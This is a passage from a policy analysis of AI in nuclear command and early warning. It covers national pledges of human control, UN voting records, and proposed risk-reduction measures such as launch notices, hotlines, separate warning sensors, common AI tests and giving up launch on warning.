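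China's November 2025 white paper says humans must take "ultimate responsibility" for weapons systems. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. An Indian delegate repeated the principle at the United Nations on 19 October, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it. It also endorsed the declaration from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the three powers' wording. Israel and North Korea do not appear to have made any such statement.

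Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep a pledge of human control. They cite the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent and think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If so, a nuclear power would be most tempted to break its pledge while losing a conventional war.

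### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The introduction warns of shorter response times and automation bias, but the numbered demands do not mention early warning.

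| Resolution | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | Committee | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, 2025 | Full Assembly | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Committee | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Full Assembly | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Nuclear disarmament in general, proposed by Japan, October 2026 | Committee | 150 | 7 | 25 |
| Civilian AI, proposed by Russia, November 2026 | Committee | 79 | 57 | 42 |

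Nine states opposed the resolution on nuclear command, according to a United Nations press release: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) notes that all nuclear weapons states opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan presumably abstained.

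France, the United Kingdom and the United States thus voted against a demand much like their own 2022 promise. This does not mean they want to automate their weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation objected to the 2025 resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime", and attributes the vote on nuclear command to the same outlook. The American position had hardened since 2024, when only Russia and North Korea opposed the military AI resolution, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

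The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on its agenda again for 2026, but it is unclear whether it has voted on a follow-up. Two other votes that autumn did little to address the issue. Japan's annual disarmament resolution noted that the NPT conference had ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The technology site CNews reports that Russia's resolution explicitly excludes military uses of AI.

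The strongest text on early warning comes from states without nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and named the risks of AI in early-warning systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

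### What the pledges leave open

In 2012 the Pentagon defined a human "in the loop" as an operator who selects specific targets and authorizes the attack on them. This definition works for a missile launcher but not for a warning centre, which has to decide whether a report is true.

Suppose, with invented figures, that software sends ten false attack reports to a warning centre over several years. An officer who can check each report against separate satellite and radar data rejects 99% of them, so an average of 0.1 reach the president. An officer who sees only a confidence score rejects half, so five reach the president. Humans review the warnings and the president decides in both cases, but the president receives fifty times as many false reports in the second case.

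McGuire argues that "no AI in NC3" is a serious misunderstanding of what the United States promised. He expects AI throughout the nuclear command system, thinks it will greatly improve early warning, and wants to reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. He has a good case against a complete ban, which would also rule out software that detects a failing sensor. But the decision is hard to separate from the warning when the president has seven minutes and almost no other information.

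Governments could instead set conditions for using AI in warning. They could require that officers have access to each sensor's data separately and record their own assessment before seeing the software's. They could also require that the list of options always include waiting. These conditions would address problems that appeared in past false alarms and in experiments, but none of the pledges contains them.

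Outsiders would also struggle to verify any such promise. Vaddi says that how each country is putting AI into its military is a well-kept secret. An inspector could see an officer at a console but could not tell how often the officer overruled the computer, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left. The pledges are still useful because a government that announced an automatic nuclear launch system, like the one in the British survey experiments, would openly break its promise and give other states a clear reason to object.

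### Launch notices and hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1988 agreement added advance notice of intercontinental and submarine-launched missile launches, which gives warning crews an innocent explanation before the missile appears. Governments could extend the 1988 agreement to shorter-range dual-capable missiles, so that announcing an Oreshnik launch would be mandatory for Russia rather than voluntary.

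Countries with launch-detection satellites can compare the notices they receive with the launches they observe, though they cannot check what warhead a missile carries. A notice also has to reach the right people. Norway announced its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews.

Once a war starts, launch notices are useful mainly to nuclear powers outside it. A country will not tell its enemy when a missile is coming, and it may fear that any other country it notifies will pass the warning on, as reportedly happened in June 2026.

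Hotlines let a government ask about something it has already detected. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis. A denial over a hotline proves little, because an attacker would also deny attacking. A caller who has launched a missile by mistake can be more convincing by giving details that the other side can check within minutes, such as where the missile will land.

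Regular test messages can verify that a line works, but they can't show whether anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A call between leaders may also take too long to arrange during an alarm. Duty officers at each side's warning centre could talk sooner. In 2000, Russia and the United States agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share launch data, but they never opened it. Both channels would need backups that do not run through military headquarters, because strikes or cyberattacks could cut the links in a war.

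### Promises not to attack warning systems

Governments could exchange lists of their warning radars, satellites and command centres and promise not to attack them. A country that lost a radar near a battlefield would then have less reason to fear that its enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 1988 for reactors and other nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists every January, but the agreement does not cover warning radars.

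But many of these systems also help in conventional fighting. A commander whose missiles are being intercepted because of a protected radar will want to destroy the radar. An owner might also shield more of its conventional work by moving it to a protected site. The promise would also have to include countries without nuclear weapons, since Ukraine and Iran carried out the radar strikes of 2024 and 2026.

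Physical attacks are fairly easy to verify. Satellite images revealed the damage in both of those cases. Cyberattacks are much harder to verify, because an intruder who only wants to spy on a warning network may leave the same traces as one preparing to disable it. SIPRI describes how a state might use AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim could respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

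A successful pledge would also make any violation more alarming. In the earlier radar example, if conventional strikes caused damage in one half-hour in a million instead of one in a thousand, the chance that a damaged radar meant a nuclear attack would rise from about 1% to 90%. If the chance of a leader firing again equals his confidence that an attack is under way, the pledge would make conventional strikes on radars a thousand times rarer but reduce the risk of a mistaken launch only about tenfold. That would still be a large improvement, provided that commanders kept the pledge when they were losing.

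### Separate sensors for nuclear warning

A state could reserve some satellites and radars for nuclear warning and use others to support conventional operations. An enemy would then have less reason to attack the warning sensors and could attack the others without impairing nuclear warning.

Separating nuclear warning from conventional operations is expensive, and a state that does it by splitting its existing sensors loses spares. Suppose a country has six satellites and needs any three of them for full coverage. If all six serve both purposes, an enemy must destroy four to open a gap in nuclear warning, but if the country reserves three for nuclear warning, destroying any one of those three opens a gap.

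The opponent also has to believe that the sensors are separate. It can see where a satellite is, but not who receives the data or whether missile defences use it. The owner could let inspectors examine ground stations, but could later reconnect the networks in secret. In a war, commanders short of conventional warning would be tempted to do so. If they resisted, the separation would keep working without the enemy's cooperation, which is a major advantage over a promise. But it has to be in place years before the war, because nobody can build and launch a new satellite network during one.

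### Common tests for AI

On behalf of the Arms Control Association, Libby Flatoff urged the parties to the ban treaty to demand technical talks among the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT. According to the association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the talks should cover best practices for AI in nuclear and dual-use military systems, and the five should report regularly on their progress. In July the association had found no active discussions of this kind among the major nuclear powers.

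Such talks could produce minimum tests that software must pass before warning crews use it, such as trials with unfamiliar missiles or jammed sensors. Governments could share test methods without sharing the software. They may be unwilling to do even that, because a test that reveals where a program fails would also show an enemy how to fool it. A government could also publish only its good results, and others would have no independent way to check.

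Testing is also harder in wartime because engineers have to keep updating the software. Repeating all the tests would delay each update, but skipping them would put unchecked software into service when mistakes are most dangerous. A warning centre could run the last fully tested version alongside the new one and show officers when the two disagree. Both versions might still make the same mistake, so the officers would also need a direct sensor feed.

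A country can test its own systems without any agreement with other countries. In 2022 the US government was planning a "failsafe review" of its nuclear systems. The *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, recommended that Congress oversee the review and that outside experts take part. It also recommended that nuclear states change their policies, where possible, to give the chain of command more time to assess a crisis.

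### Giving up launch on warning

The most direct way to gain time is to stop planning to fire before enemy warheads land. A false alarm could still frighten a government, but the government would have no plan to launch in response. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the American and Russian warning systems are equivalent, so if the United States alone gave up launch on warning and kept to that decision, the estimated risk of a mistaken launch would fall by roughly half.

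Defenders of launch on warning argue that silo-based missiles might not survive long enough to be used. But the United States would still have submarines at sea, so an attacker could not escape retaliation by destroying the silos. Retaliating after an attack on the leadership is harder, because surviving submarines are useless if nobody can send them an order. A government that intends to wait rather than launch on warning therefore needs command links that can survive a strike and a lawful successor who can use them.

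A government can give up launch on warning either by changing its plans and exercises or by making its missiles physically unable to fire quickly, for example by storing the warheads elsewhere. Campaigners call the physical step "de-alerting", and India has proposed it in an annual UN resolution since 1998. Outsiders cannot verify a change in secret war plans, but they could use inspections and satellites to check whether warheads had returned to the missiles.

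But de-alerting could fail in a conventional war because, if both sides started returning warheads to their missiles, each might fear that the other would finish first and strike. A change of plans does not create this race. It can also prevent a government's own mistakes without verification, although a change that an opponent cannot see may not reassure that opponent.

A president could still reverse the decision under pressure. This would be harder if planners had removed the prepared options for an early launch and crews no longer practised it. The change would also make losing sensors less dangerous, because a government that plans to wait can retaliate without them.
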